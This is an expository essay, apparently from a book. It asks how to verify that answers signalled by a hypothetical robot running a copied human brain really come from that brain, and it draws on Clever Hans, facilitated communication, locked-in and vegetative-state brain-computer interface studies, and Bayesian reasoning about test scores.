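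Pfungst eventually noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking Hans a question, to look at his hoof, and that they relaxed and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the head go up. Pfungst then took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while visitors thought of a number, and could usually tell when to stop. Neither the visitors nor von Osten knew they were giving a signal.

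Hans controlled his hoof, so examining it would not have uncovered the mistake. A copied brain might likewise control its lamps perfectly but get every answer from the questioner's face. The robot sees as well as a person and needs only one bit from her, much less than Hans needed to stop tapping at eleven. She could supply that bit by glancing towards the correct lamp, or by habitually asking "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, since the robot could learn to change its answer whenever it heard the phrase.

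### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper holds the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person points at letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, an American professor of education, brought it to the United States around 1990. Parents received fluent letters from children who had never seemed able to use language. Most helpers believed they were only steadying the hand.

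Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested the method in 1993 on twelve people with autism and their regular helpers at a centre in New York State. They showed each pair pictures of everyday objects, and neither person could see the other's picture. The two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different, and sometimes the helper saw none. Nobody typed the correct name of a picture that the helper had not seen. When the pictures differed, the typed word sometimes named the helper's picture.

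Trials in which the helper and the patient see different things are the most informative. If the helper sees nothing and the typing fails, a supporter of the method can blame nerves or an unfriendly room. But if the patient sees a key, the helper sees a cup and the typed word is "cup", the helper must have written it. That happened when the speech pathologist Howard Shane tested a teenager in Maine whose typed messages included accusations of sexual abuse against her family. Her helper, Janyce Boynton, accepted the result, gave up the method and has since campaigned against it.

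Testers can also use message passing, in which the helper leaves the room, somebody shows or tells the patient something, and the helper comes back and asks about it. A 2018 review by Bronwyn Hemsley and colleagues found no new evidence that people with disabilities had written the messages typed with a helper's support.

Rom Houben, a Belgian, was 20 when a car crash in 1983 left him unresponsive, and for two decades doctors believed he was unconscious. In 2006 the neurologist Steven Laureys and his team in Liège concluded from a careful bedside examination and a brain scan that he was conscious. In November 2009 newspapers around the world printed what he had apparently typed about those years, including a description of screaming without making a sound. Television footage showed a speech therapist holding his hand and moving it rapidly over a touchscreen, sometimes while his eyes seemed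 to be shut.

Laureys's team then used message passing. With the therapist out of the room, they presented Houben with fifteen words and objects, then brought her back and asked him to type, with her help, what each had been. He got none right, and in early 2010 Laureys acknowledged that the messages were not Houben's. This did not change the diagnosis, which had never depended on the typing. Houben may well have been conscious the whole time, even though someone else wrote the memoirs attributed to him.

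The robot has no hand for a helper to guide, but people and software can still shape its answers. A technician may decide whether a brief flicker counts as an answer, and spelling software may finish a word after two letters. Chil, who could say only three words, relied on his family to supply nearly all the words in their conversations, but he could reject a wrong guess in his own voice. The robot loses that ability if the technician who proposes a word also decides whether the robot accepted it.

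### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Even when the questioner is honest and silent, the decoder can produce the answers itself. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about brain models with a deliberately absurd animal, a simulated fly's body with a worm's nervous system. The worm has no legs and 302 neurons, fewer than the number of motor neurons a fly uses for its legs alone.

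The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the angles and motion of its legs and body. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or smell. The activity spread through the worm's wiring, which stayed fixed. An artificial neural network then read the worm's motor neurons and drove 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The team trained only this network, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. It was rewarded for moving the joints as real walking flies do.

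The creature walked very realistically, but Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless" and say it teaches nothing about worms or flies. The worm's nervous system jumbled the signals from the legs and passed them on, and the trained decoder turned them into steps.

Engineers call this reservoir computing, and the reservoir doesn't have to be alive or even complicated. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used small motors to play recordings of the words "zero" and "one" into a bucket of water, filmed the ripples, and trained a simple program to identify each word from the ripples. The program succeeded, but its success isn't evidence that the water understood numbers.

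A decoder could use the robot's copied brain in the same way. The sound of each question activates the brain's hearing areas, whether or not the brain understands the question. A decoder trained on enough questions and correct answers could learn to recognise each question from this activity and supply the answer itself. The lamps would then show correct answers about Paris and Peru even if the rest of the brain were dead.

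With so many neurons to choose from, even a very simple decoder can appear to succeed. Suppose it multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds the results and lights the yes lamp if the total exceeds a threshold. With 19 neurons and 20 training questions, an engineer can adjust 20 numbers (the 19 weights and the threshold), which is almost always enough to produce any pattern of answers, even a random one. The robot has 86 billion neurons, so perfect performance on the training questions shows nothing about who is answering.

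Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they did not try one. A reviewer asked them to, and also asked them to shuffle the worm's connections and see whether the fly still walked. Another reviewer pointed out that worms move rhythmically too, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The experiment shows that a realistic fly walk doesn't require a fly's brain, but without the comparison we can't tell how much the worm's network contributed.

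Outside researchers drew the same lesson in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called a random network an important control for anyone who combines wiring maps with trained software. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia thought a random network might also have made Eon's virtual fly walk. One of the reviewers asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had put a fly's brain in it and had not known from the start. The robot's engineer is in that position because she believes she has installed the right brain.

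### The study that found answers in noise

In 2014 Gallegos-Ayala and colleagues reported that a completely locked-in patient had answered yes-no questions through changes in the brain's blood oxygen. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) seemed to confirm this in a larger study that included the same patient. The four participants had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Two had been completely locked in for some time, and two were entering that state and no longer had a reliable way to answer. A cap shone near-infrared light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. The patients heard statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France" and thought yes or no in reply. A program learned to separate the two responses, and the team reported that it classified more than 70 percent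 of new ones correctly.

The team had chosen familiar statements because earlier attempts, which asked such patients to control a brain signal by effort, had failed. The researchers speculated that people who can never act on their wishes gradually stop forming them, but might still silently agree or disagree without trying.

Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the same university, Tübingen, examined the published data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). He trained a similar program on each day's recordings and tested it on recordings not used in training. Its average accuracy was 49.4 percent, and it did not do significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

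Spüler also found out why the original statistics had shown a difference between yes and no. The team had averaged the recordings over all the statements and sessions before comparing the averages across the 20 measuring points on the head. This hid how much the responses varied from one statement to the next. The team had also treated the 20 points as independent, although they all pick up much the same signal, so nearly the same evidence was counted 20 times. To show that the method was at fault, Spüler split the recordings at random into two groups, regardless of whether the answer was yes or no. He did this ten times, and the method gave a significant difference between the groups every time.

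His reanalysis was limited because the team had not released all its data or every setting of its program. He could not repeat its classification exactly or explain how it had scored over 70 percent during the live sessions. In *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary published the same day, Scherer (2019) attributed the disagreement to method. Scherer also warned that missing detail makes such results hard to repeat and that people readily see what they hope to see.

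The journal withdrew the paper that December. Its notice, *Retraction* (2019), cites scientific misconduct findings by the university and the DFG, Germany's main public research funder. The DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) reports that the two researchers it investigated, Niels Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary, had not filmed every session, though they claimed to have, and had left out much of the data without making this clear. The DFG did not rule on whether such patients can communicate. The paper's authors stood by their work and refused to sign the retraction. Birbaumer went to court, and DFG (2022) describes the settlement, which ended the sanctions at the start of 2023. Both sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures properly, but they kept their own positions on whether there had been misconduct, which the court never decided.

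Suppose somebody had used that decoder to ask a patient whether he wanted to go on living. If Spüler is right, a lamp would have lit to show his supposed answer, but that answer would have been random.

Other claims from those years are hard to judge because the samples are so small. Guger, Spataro and colleagues (2017), in *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients*, tested three completely locked-in patients, who had to count vibrations on one wrist and ignore those on the other. Spüler objects that the claim of communication rested on ten trials and that the results did not differ significantly from chance. Random guessing gets seven or more out of ten right 17 percent of the time. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* followed three patients for 27 months as they chose between flickering green and blue lights, and reports a median accuracy of 83.3 percent. The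 result is more encouraging because one patient went on answering yes-no questions this way after becoming completely locked in, but only one did.

### A patient who spelled out sentences

The best evidence that such a patient can produce his own answers comes from *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos, Birbaumer and colleagues, 2022). It describes a man in his thirties who had lost even the eye movements his family had relied on to understand him. In March 2019, surgeons implanted two arrays of 64 electrodes each in areas of his brain that control movement.

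The team first asked him to answer questions with known answers by trying to move his eyes as he used to, and then by imagining moving his hands, tongue or feet, but found no signal it could use. On day 86 it began playing him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing of a few of his neurons, and asked him to match it to a high or low target tone. By day 98 he could do this. He could then answer yes by holding the tone high and no by holding it low. From day 106 he used this code to choose letters as a synthetic voice read them out.

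In the practice blocks before spelling, he matched the target in 4,936 of 5,700 trials, or 86.6 percent. An answer that accurate carries at most 0.43 bits by the formula for noisy lamps. Spelling was slow, at about one character a minute, and produced intelligible text on only 44 of the 107 days the team tried it. On good days he asked for curry with potatoes, a beer, a different position for his head and a loud album by the band Tool. He invited his four-year-old son to watch a film with him, and wrote to the researchers in English and to his family in German.

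His spelling is much better evidence that he was producing the answers than his practice scores, which would not prove much alone. In practice, the target tone sounded just before each response, and a high tone might by itself raise the activity of some neurons, with no decision on his part. When he spelled, no target indicated which letter to pick. Chance cannot account for the longer sentences either. He had 30 options at each step, so there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible strings of twenty characters. If about a million of those make sense, as Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter implies, random choices would produce a sensible one about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts.

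The decoder is also unlikely to be the source of the answers. It compared the combined firing rate of one to four channels with two thresholds, so it could not store facts about curry. In this respect, it differs completely from the network that made the fly walk.

The researchers are harder to rule out. They chose the channels and retuned the settings by hand during each day, and they could see the phrase on their screen as it grew. Three of them judged which messages were intelligible. The family or an experimenter had to agree on the meaning of misspelled ones, such as "kop?f immerlqz gerad", which they took as a request to keep his head straight. Nothing suggests that anyone steered the messages, and the content often seems to have come from him. Still, the paper reports no test like Houben's, in which the patient learns something that nobody operating the equipment knows. Such a test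 could have been done in an afternoon, and it would have been worth doing given what happened to the 2017 paper.

Later work has not filled that gap. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, looked back at sessions with a completely paralysed person to find out what learning to control an implanted array depends on. Birbaumer co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes far more fluent systems for people with the same disease, including one that decoded attempted speech for over eight months and an implant that a patient used at home for about seven years. According to the 2022 paper, participants in earlier implant trials apparently still had some muscle control. A user who can still move an eye can object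 when the machine gets a word wrong, but a completely locked-in patient cannot provide this independent check on authorship.

Adama and Bogdan (2025), in *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG*, treat the 2022 case as proof that communication is possible, but point to another weakness in how these decoders are built. In the sessions they analysed, each set of training questions had ten with the answer yes and ten with the answer no, and the software assumed that the patient answered every one. Nobody can tell from outside whether a completely locked-in patient is conscious at a given moment. If he slept through half the set, half of the decoder's training data came from a sleeping brain. The robot's engineer, however, can check the log to see whether the copied brain was awake.

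### A test for the robot

Each of these cases suggests a control, and testers could apply all of them to the robot in a few days.

| Control | What the testers do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Blind questioner | Somebody who does not know the right answers asks the questions | Cues from the questioner's face, voice or timing |
| Fixed decoder | The builder finishes tuning the decoder and hands a sealed copy to an outsider before the test | Retuning until the answers look right |
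| Random network | The testers replace the copied brain with a randomly wired network and repeat the whole procedure | A decoder that answers from the mere echo of a question |
| Private information | The copied brain alone sees or hears the fact it will be asked about | Any author outside the copied brain that does not have the fact |

The builder should train the decoder on commands, never on questions. A voice tells the robot "left" or "right" in random order, the robot imagines moving that hand, and the decoder learns to tell the two apart. Because this training includes no questions paired with answers, the decoder cannot have learned any answers from it. The decoder should also be as simple as the one in the 2022 study and read only the neurons assigned to it, with no connection to the cameras and microphones. If it drifts during the test, the builder may retune it with a new set of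 commands, but not with the test questions, and an outsider should record every change.

For a fair comparison, the random network should have the same number of neurons and connections as the copied brain and a similar overall level of activity, and the builder should train a new decoder for it with the same commands and effort. If the testers replace the copied brain but keep its old decoder, the lamps will almost certainly stop signaling answers reliably, because that decoder depends on particular neurons behaving in particular ways. That failure would prove very little. With its own decoder, the random network may pass the training, because the sounds of "left" and "right" produce different patterns of activity in any network. But the test questions contain neither word where it would help, so the random network's score there should drop to about 50 percent. If it scores 85 percent and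 the copied brain scores 90, most of the robot's apparent success comes from the equipment around the brain.

To give the robot information that the questioner lacks, a computer tosses a virtual coin and shows the robot a cup or a spoon on a screen in an otherwise empty room. After the screen goes dark, a questioner who hasn't seen the picture comes in and asks, "Was it a cup?" She leaves before anyone marks the answer. In some rounds, the testers can also show her a picture and let her believe that the robot saw the same one. If the lamps then match her picture instead of the robot's, she is the source of the answers. Shane identified the source in the same way, using a key and a cup.

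With 40 such rounds and a pass mark of 30, answers chosen by coin toss would pass about one time in 900. A robot that always knows the answer would pass more than 99 times in 100 if its lamps are right 90 percent of the time, but would fail more often than not if they are right only 70 percent of the time. The testers should therefore first use commands to measure how reliable the lamps are, then choose the length of the test. With 200 rounds and a pass mark of 122, the robot whose lamps are right 70 percent of the time would nearly always pass, while coin tosses would pass no more often than before.

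The robot might still pass without answering anything. The picture of the cup leaves a trace in the brain's visual areas, and the decoder might happen to respond directly to that trace. The test can rule this out by privately varying which lamp means yes. Before each round, another coin toss sets the rule, and the robot hears it in a recording that no one else can hear. A decoder responding only to the trace would light the same lamp under either rule, so it would be right half the time. The robot can do better only if something inside the copied brain combines the picture, the rule and the question.

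Passing a test shows who was answering only at the time of the test. Decoders drift, and the patient in the 2022 study needed his retuned several times a day. In any conversation that matters, the questioner could therefore mix in private-information questions at random, perhaps one in every five. If the robot has answered 18 of the last 20 correctly, she has a current estimate of how far to trust its next answer. If it has answered only 11 correctly, she should stop and have someone check the decoder before asking anything important.

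## What a run of correct answers shows

Suppose the robot has passed these controls, so something in the copied brain determines which lamp lights. A questioner then asks it 20 questions with known answers, and it gets 16 right. How much this proves depends on what she asked about and how easily something without understanding could have scored as well.

### Counting right answers

A robot that guesses is equally likely to produce any of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of right and wrong answers to 20 questions. Of these patterns, 6,196 contain at least 16 right answers, so the probability of guessing that well is 0.006, or about one in 170. Short tests are much easier to pass by luck. With six questions, seven of the 64 patterns contain at least five right answers, a probability of 0.11.

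It is easy to mistake 0.006 for the probability that the robot was guessing. It is only how often a guesser would do this well, and the questioner also needs to know how often a robot that understands her would get the same score. Suppose a mind that understands the questions would answer 90 percent of them correctly, after allowing for errors in the lamps. This mind is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as a guesser to get a given question right, and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely to get it wrong. For 16 right answers and four wrong ones, the ratio is

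1.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 19.

This mind is therefore about 19 times as likely as a guesser to get that score, so the questioner multiplies her earlier odds by 19. If she gave the robot a 10 percent chance of understanding her, her odds were 1 to 9 and are now 19 to 9, or about 68 percent. The same score would raise a starting estimate of 1 percent to only 16 percent, and one of 50 percent to 95 percent.

| Right answers | Chance that a guesser does at least as well | Odds for a 90 percent accurate mind over a guesser | A 10 percent belief becomes |
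|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 0.11 | 3.8 to 1 | 30 percent |
| 6 of 6 | 0.016 | 34 to 1 | 79 percent |
| 14 of 20 | 0.058 | 1 to 4 | 3 percent |
| 15 of 20 | 0.021 | 2 to 1 | 19 percent |
| 16 of 20 | 0.006 | 19 to 1 | 68 percent |
| 18 of 20 | 0.0002 | 1,600 to 1 | 99 percent |

A score of 15 would be statistically significant in most journals, where the probability must be below 0.05, but it is only weak evidence that a mind, not a guesser, is answering. A mind as accurate as the questioner assumes would seldom get five questions wrong. A score of 14 even makes her less confident that a mind is answering. But if the lamps are less accurate than she thought, that conclusion is wrong, because a mind that answers with 70 percent accuracy is five times as likely as a guesser to score exactly 14. She should therefore use the lamps' measured accuracy in the formula.

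She also has to count every test. A guesser who takes the six-question test six times has an even chance of getting five or more right at least once. If a hospital asked 40 patients 20 questions each and all of them were guessing, there would be a 21 percent chance that at least one patient would score 16 or more.

These odds compare the robot only with a guesser. A language model, or a table that happened to contain the questions, might also answer 90 percent of them correctly. The ratio between either of these and an understanding mind would then stay at 1, however many questions of the same kind she asked.

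### Imagined tennis

Researchers faced a similar problem with patients in a vegetative state, now often called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. These patients open their eyes, but their behavior shows no sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a severe head injury. They put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. According to a 2024 review, *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, blood flow increased in distinct regions for each task, as it did in healthy volunteers.

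Some critics suspected that the word "tennis" had set off the activity automatically. Owen's team replied that it lasted half a minute at a time, until they told the woman to rest, whereas an automatic response to a word soon fades. Their reply is persuasive, but she had only followed instructions and had not answered any questions.

Martin Monti and colleagues took that further step in 2010. They scanned 54 patients, five of whom could produce the right brain activity on request. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) notes that two of the five had a diagnosis of vegetative state and three were minimally conscious, meaning they showed inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness. With one man, Monti's team assigned one kind of imagery to yes and the other to no, and asked six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander.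 The prompt to respond was always the word "answer", so it could not have triggered imagery of tennis in one case and of a house in the other.

The man answered five of the six questions correctly. His answer to the sixth was unreadable because the scan showed almost no activity in the regions the team was watching. The team could not tell whether he had fallen asleep, missed the question, decided not to answer or lost awareness.

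If the sixth answer had been wrong rather than unreadable, his score would favour a 90 percent accurate mind over a guesser by only 3.8 to 1. With the unreadable answer left out, five right answers out of five favour it by 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1, which is about what 16 right answers out of 20 would give. Leaving it out is fair if the rule for calling an answer unreadable doesn't depend on which answer would have been right. Otherwise a team could discard wrong answers by calling them unreadable.

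Coin-toss odds also overstate the chance that a brain that isn't following the questions would answer correctly. Such a brain would usually produce neither the yes pattern nor the no pattern, because producing the right one means keeping up the activity for minutes. The man's answers are therefore stronger evidence that he understood the questions and remembered his family than the odds suggest. They are little evidence of whether he could reason through an unfamiliar problem, because nobody asked him to.

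### Three patients in dispute

Few hospitals can repeatedly put unresponsive patients in a scanner, so researchers looked for a bedside test. In 2011 Damian Cruse, Owen and colleagues tried electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They asked patients to imagine squeezing a hand on some trials and wiggling their toes on others, and trained a program to tell the recordings apart. They reported success with three of 16 patients in a vegetative state and nine of 12 healthy volunteers.

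In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013), Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues disputed the patients' results, mainly because of the order of the trials. According to its *Webappendix*, the patients imagined hand movements for a whole block of trials, then toe movements for another block, with no more than two blocks of the same kind in a row, so the instructions did not come in random order.

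Brain recordings drift as a patient becomes drowsy or an electrode dries out, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the patient is imagining. A program may learn to recognise a stretch of the session and appear to recognise a thought. Trials from the same stretch also tend to be right or wrong together, so they do not count as independent evidence.

The same thing could happen with the robot. Suppose a guesser answers 20 questions in four blocks of five, and drift makes the answers in each block either all right or all wrong. To get at least 15 right, the guesser needs three or four right blocks, and the chance of that is 5 in 16, or 31 percent. If the answers were independent, the chance of at least 15 right would be 2 percent.

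When Goldfine and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence, they no longer found convincing evidence that the three patients had followed commands. Medical Xpress' *Science needs a second opinion* (2013) described a challenge to the statistics, methods and findings of a highly publicised study. Cruse's team defended its results, arguing that the critics had corrected for multiple comparisons more strictly than anyone in the field, including the critics themselves, routinely did with patients. Discover's *Another Scuffle In The Coma Ward* quotes that reply but considers the patients' recordings unreliable anyway because they are full of spikes from muscles.

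The reanalysis removes a reason for thinking that the three patients were aware, but it doesn't show that they were unaware. In a follow-up, *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) simplified the method and reported evidence of attempted movement from a patient who had been diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years. They asked the patient to try to move each hand, with rests in between, and recorded from only four places on the scalp.

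Questioners can protect the robot's test from drift by randomly mixing questions whose correct answer is yes with questions whose correct answer is no. They should also mix the subjects. If all the memory questions came first and all the reasoning questions last, a decoder that grew worse over the hour would make the robot look bad at reasoning but not at remembering.

### Why a missing answer proves little

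The largest study of this kind shows how often such tests miss people who can follow commands. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) combined results from 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. Examiners first used a standard bedside scale to look for visible responses to commands. The researchers then gave the patients mental tasks, such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, during fMRI, EEG or both.

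Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 percent) responded in their brain activity, a condition called cognitive motor dissociation. This rate was higher than earlier studies had found. The 60 included 28 of the 140 patients classed as unconscious on the bedside scale.

The other 112 patients could follow commands in front of an examiner, for example by moving a hand when asked. The same brain tests detected a response in only 43 of them (38 percent) and missed the other 69.

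Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that a silent patient can follow commands, and the test finds a response in 38 percent of patients who can and, through false alarms, in 5 percent of those who cannot. A positive result would raise the doctor's estimate to 88 percent, but a negative result would lower it only to 39 percent. If the test instead found a response in 90 percent of patients who can follow commands, a negative result would lower the estimate to about 10 percent.

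| Result | Test that detects 38 percent | Test that detects 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Response found | 50 percent becomes 88 | 50 percent becomes 95 |
| No response found | 50 percent becomes 39 | 50 percent becomes 10 |

Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. Imagining a movement repeatedly for minutes may take more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once. The researchers also set a strict threshold for counting a response, to avoid false alarms. Patients' alertness rises and falls, and most had only one kind of brain test. Among the unresponsive patients who had both fMRI and EEG, 46 percent responded on at least one, compared with 18 percent of those who had only fMRI and 13 percent of those who had only EEG. Even among healthy people, the centres' methods had detected only 70 to 100 percent.

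These figures don't reliably show how many of the 241 silent patients could follow commands. If the tests catch 38 percent of people who can, the 60 silent patients they caught would imply a total of about 156. But that estimate assumes that there were no false alarms and that silent patients are as easy to detect as the others, and neither assumption is safe. The detection rate ranged from 2 to 45 percent between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients. fMRI and EEG also agreed with each other hardly more often than chance, so it is reasonable to doubt some of the positive results as well as the negative ones.

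Smaller studies support the same conclusion. *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following* (2017) reports that a test using imagined tennis identified nine of ten healthy people but none of the three patients who visibly followed commands. Results from healthy people therefore don't reliably predict how many injured people a test will miss. In *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (2025), a light-based measurement of blood oxygen detected responses to a tongue-movement task in 18 healthy volunteers (95 percent) and in eight of 23 unresponsive patients.

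In *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, a review of the light-based method, Kazazian, Kolisnyk and colleagues (2026) warn that a negative result cannot reliably indicate a lack of awareness. They cite a study that detected responses in 13 of 19 patients who could visibly follow commands. It also detected responses in seven patients who could not, and these count as false alarms when the test's accuracy is calculated. Yet those seven were more likely than the others to have a good outcome six months later, so some may have been aware when tested. Testers looking for hidden awareness have no known correct answers to check their results against.

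Their review also describes a yes-no code that the robot's builder should avoid. Patients imagined a movement for yes and rested for no, so a patient who fell asleep would appear to answer no. One of five minimally conscious patients answered all five questions consistently. If five people guessed the answers, there would be a 15 percent chance that at least one got all five right.

Doctors also miss awareness that can be detected without a brain scan. *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (2009) compared the clinical team's agreed diagnosis with a structured examination using a standard scale. Of 44 patients whom the team considered vegetative, 18 showed signs of awareness in the examination, most often by fixing their eyes on something or following it. Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues (2018) describe one such misdiagnosis in *Conscious While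 Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years*.

Bodien and colleagues could measure how often their test missed patients because 112 of them could also respond visibly. There is no group of robots known to understand speech, so nobody can say what proportion a lamp test would miss. If the lamps stay dark through all 20 questions, the questioner has learned only that the test did not work that day. She should check that the copy is awake, try a different mental act for operating the lamps and return on another day before she draws any conclusion about its mind.

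### Six right out of six

To test at the bedside whether a patient can communicate accurately, clinicians usually use part of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, the examination that Bodien and colleagues used. As Aubinet, Gillet and Regnier (2025) explain in *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*, the examiner asks six yes-no questions about what is happening, such as "Am I clapping my hand right now?" or "Am I touching my ear right now?" A patient who gets all six right has functional communication and, by definition, has emerged from the minimally conscious state. Patients can also show that they have emerged by using common objects properly.

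A guesser meets the standard of six right answers out of six only once in 64 attempts, but a patient who understands everything and answers with 90 percent accuracy fails it 47 percent of the time. A test of 20 questions with a pass mark of 16 is better on both counts. A guesser passes about once in 170 attempts, and the 90 percent accurate patient passes 96 percent of the time. An exhausted patient may not last for 20 questions, though a robot on mains power probably would.

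Evidence from patients also suggests that six out of six is too strict. Aubinet and colleagues cite a study of fully conscious people with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, half of whom this scale would have diagnosed as minimally conscious. Even patients who have clearly regained consciousness after a head injury may find such questions difficult. Someone who cannot say "yes" has to remember a code, such as looking up for yes, while holding the question and the answer in mind. In one survey, almost half the clinicians in specialist rehabilitation units lacked confidence in these questions.

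A low score can therefore have at least three causes besides a lack of awareness: the patient may have lost language, forgotten the code or made a slip. With the robot, a faulty lamp is another possible cause. Lowering the pass mark allows for slips and lamp faults but not for lost language, because a robot whose copied language areas had failed would still score about ten out of 20, however alert it was. To find out whether the robot has lost language, a questioner needs questions that test one ability at a time.

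### Asking patients different kinds of question

du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, tried this with patients in hospitals, care homes and private houses. They recruited 42, of whom 14 had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, 17 were minimally conscious and 11 were locked in, one of them completely. The patients learned to imagine two different movements, one for each answer. The 28 who completed the earlier stages then went on to questions.

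The questions covered the patient's life, simple logic, numbers and letters, and the present situation. A relative or carer recorded them, since a familiar voice might hold a patient's attention. Each run contained 48 questions from two of the four subjects. The team asked each question twice, once with a true ending and once with a false one. For example, "Is your name …?" came once with the patient's name and once with somebody else's, and the two versions appeared in random order among the other questions.

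In their question-level analysis, du Bois and colleagues report average accuracies of 76 to 78 percent for unresponsive and minimally conscious patients, and above 80 percent for locked-in patients. Taken at face value, these results are remarkable, because an unresponsive patient who correctly answered 77 percent of a long series of questions about logic would clearly not be vegetative.

The figures need heavy discounting, though. The team calculated them afterwards and did not use them to converse with anyone. For each run, it tried many settings of its program, up to 84 by the ranges it gives, and kept the most accurate one. It then compared the best moment in the 6.6 seconds after each question with the best moment in the one second before. A longer search will usually find a higher peak, even in noise. The same procedure gave accuracies of 54 to 65.5 percent before the patients could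 have begun to answer, so 50 percent is not the right figure for chance. Du Bois and colleagues say that other statistical methods led them to the same conclusions, but acknowledge that they have not shown that a patient can answer a single question reliably.

Because each patient's movements for yes and no stayed the same, the program might also be detecting a reaction to the false ending instead of an imagined movement. A brain may respond differently when a familiar voice says the wrong name, whether or not the patient is imagining a movement. This possibility remains until the team alternates the movements, as it plans to do. Such a reaction might help explain why the unresponsive patients did better with questions than in training and, in the runs that the team counted as successful, slightly outperformed the minimally conscious patients. The team credits the familiar voices, or awareness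 that bedside examinations had missed. Only five unresponsive patients had successful runs, too few for the comparison to decide between these explanations.

Few specialists test patients in this way. In 2024, Schnakers and colleagues surveyed 96 experts from several countries using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same survey repeatedly and sees a summary of the replies between rounds. Ninety percent examined patients' behaviour at the bedside. Only 28 percent used tasks that patients perform mentally, and about 13 percent used brain-computer interfaces.

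The 75 experts who completed both rounds agreed on the name "covert awareness" for the condition of patients who can respond only through their brain activity. They preferred it to "cognitive motor dissociation" and rejected "functional locked-in syndrome". Their definition covers patients who can "follow command and/or communicate" by changing their brain activity, so it includes both the woman who imagined tennis on request and the man who answered questions about his family. The panel did not try to agree on a test, so there is no expert standard yet for how many questions, or which ones, a patient must answer correctly through a decoder.

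### Questions for the robot

A questioner could test the robot separately on memory, knowledge of words, awareness of its situation and reasoning about new cases, with 20 questions on each. The correct answer should be yes for half the questions in each group. She could then see which parts of the copy work. McKinstry's test combined abilities like these in a single score.

She should write the questions as reversed pairs, which differ as little as possible but have opposite answers. For example, *Evaluation of residual cognition in patients with disorders of consciousness* (2023) asked patients to confirm their correct family name and later asked about an incorrect one. As with Winograd schemas, a machine that relies on what the two questions share will get only one right.

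| Ability | Question with the answer yes | Question with the answer no | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | "Did you teach at Hill Road School?" | "Did you teach at Mill Road School?" | A file of facts about the teacher |
| Words | "Does a pear grow on a tree?" | "Does a bear grow on a tree?" | A language model |
| Situation | "Am I clapping my hands?" (she is) | "Am I clapping my hands?" (she isn't) | A camera with software that recognises actions |
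| Reasoning | "Anna puts a key in the red drawer and goes out. Ben moves it to the blue one. Will Anna look in the red drawer first?" | The same question, except that Anna watches Ben move the key | A language model, or a program written for such stories |

Pairs also help her interpret mistakes. If the lamps are at fault, the robot should signal yes to both questions about as often as it signals no to both. If most of its mistakes are yes to both, it may be agreeing with whatever it cannot follow, as people often do. She should ask the two questions far apart, because hearing about Mill Road soon after Hill Road reveals that one of them is wrong. With the robot, a technician can avoid this problem by restoring the copy's saved state before the second question.

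The hardest part of testing memory is finding answers that the testers can trust, because people forget things and families misremember them. The best time to prepare is before the scan, when the teacher can still speak. She answers several hundred questions about her life twice, a month apart, and the testers keep only those that she and a relative answered the same way both times. They leave out everything that happened after the scan, because the robot could know about it only if someone had told it, and they lock the list away.

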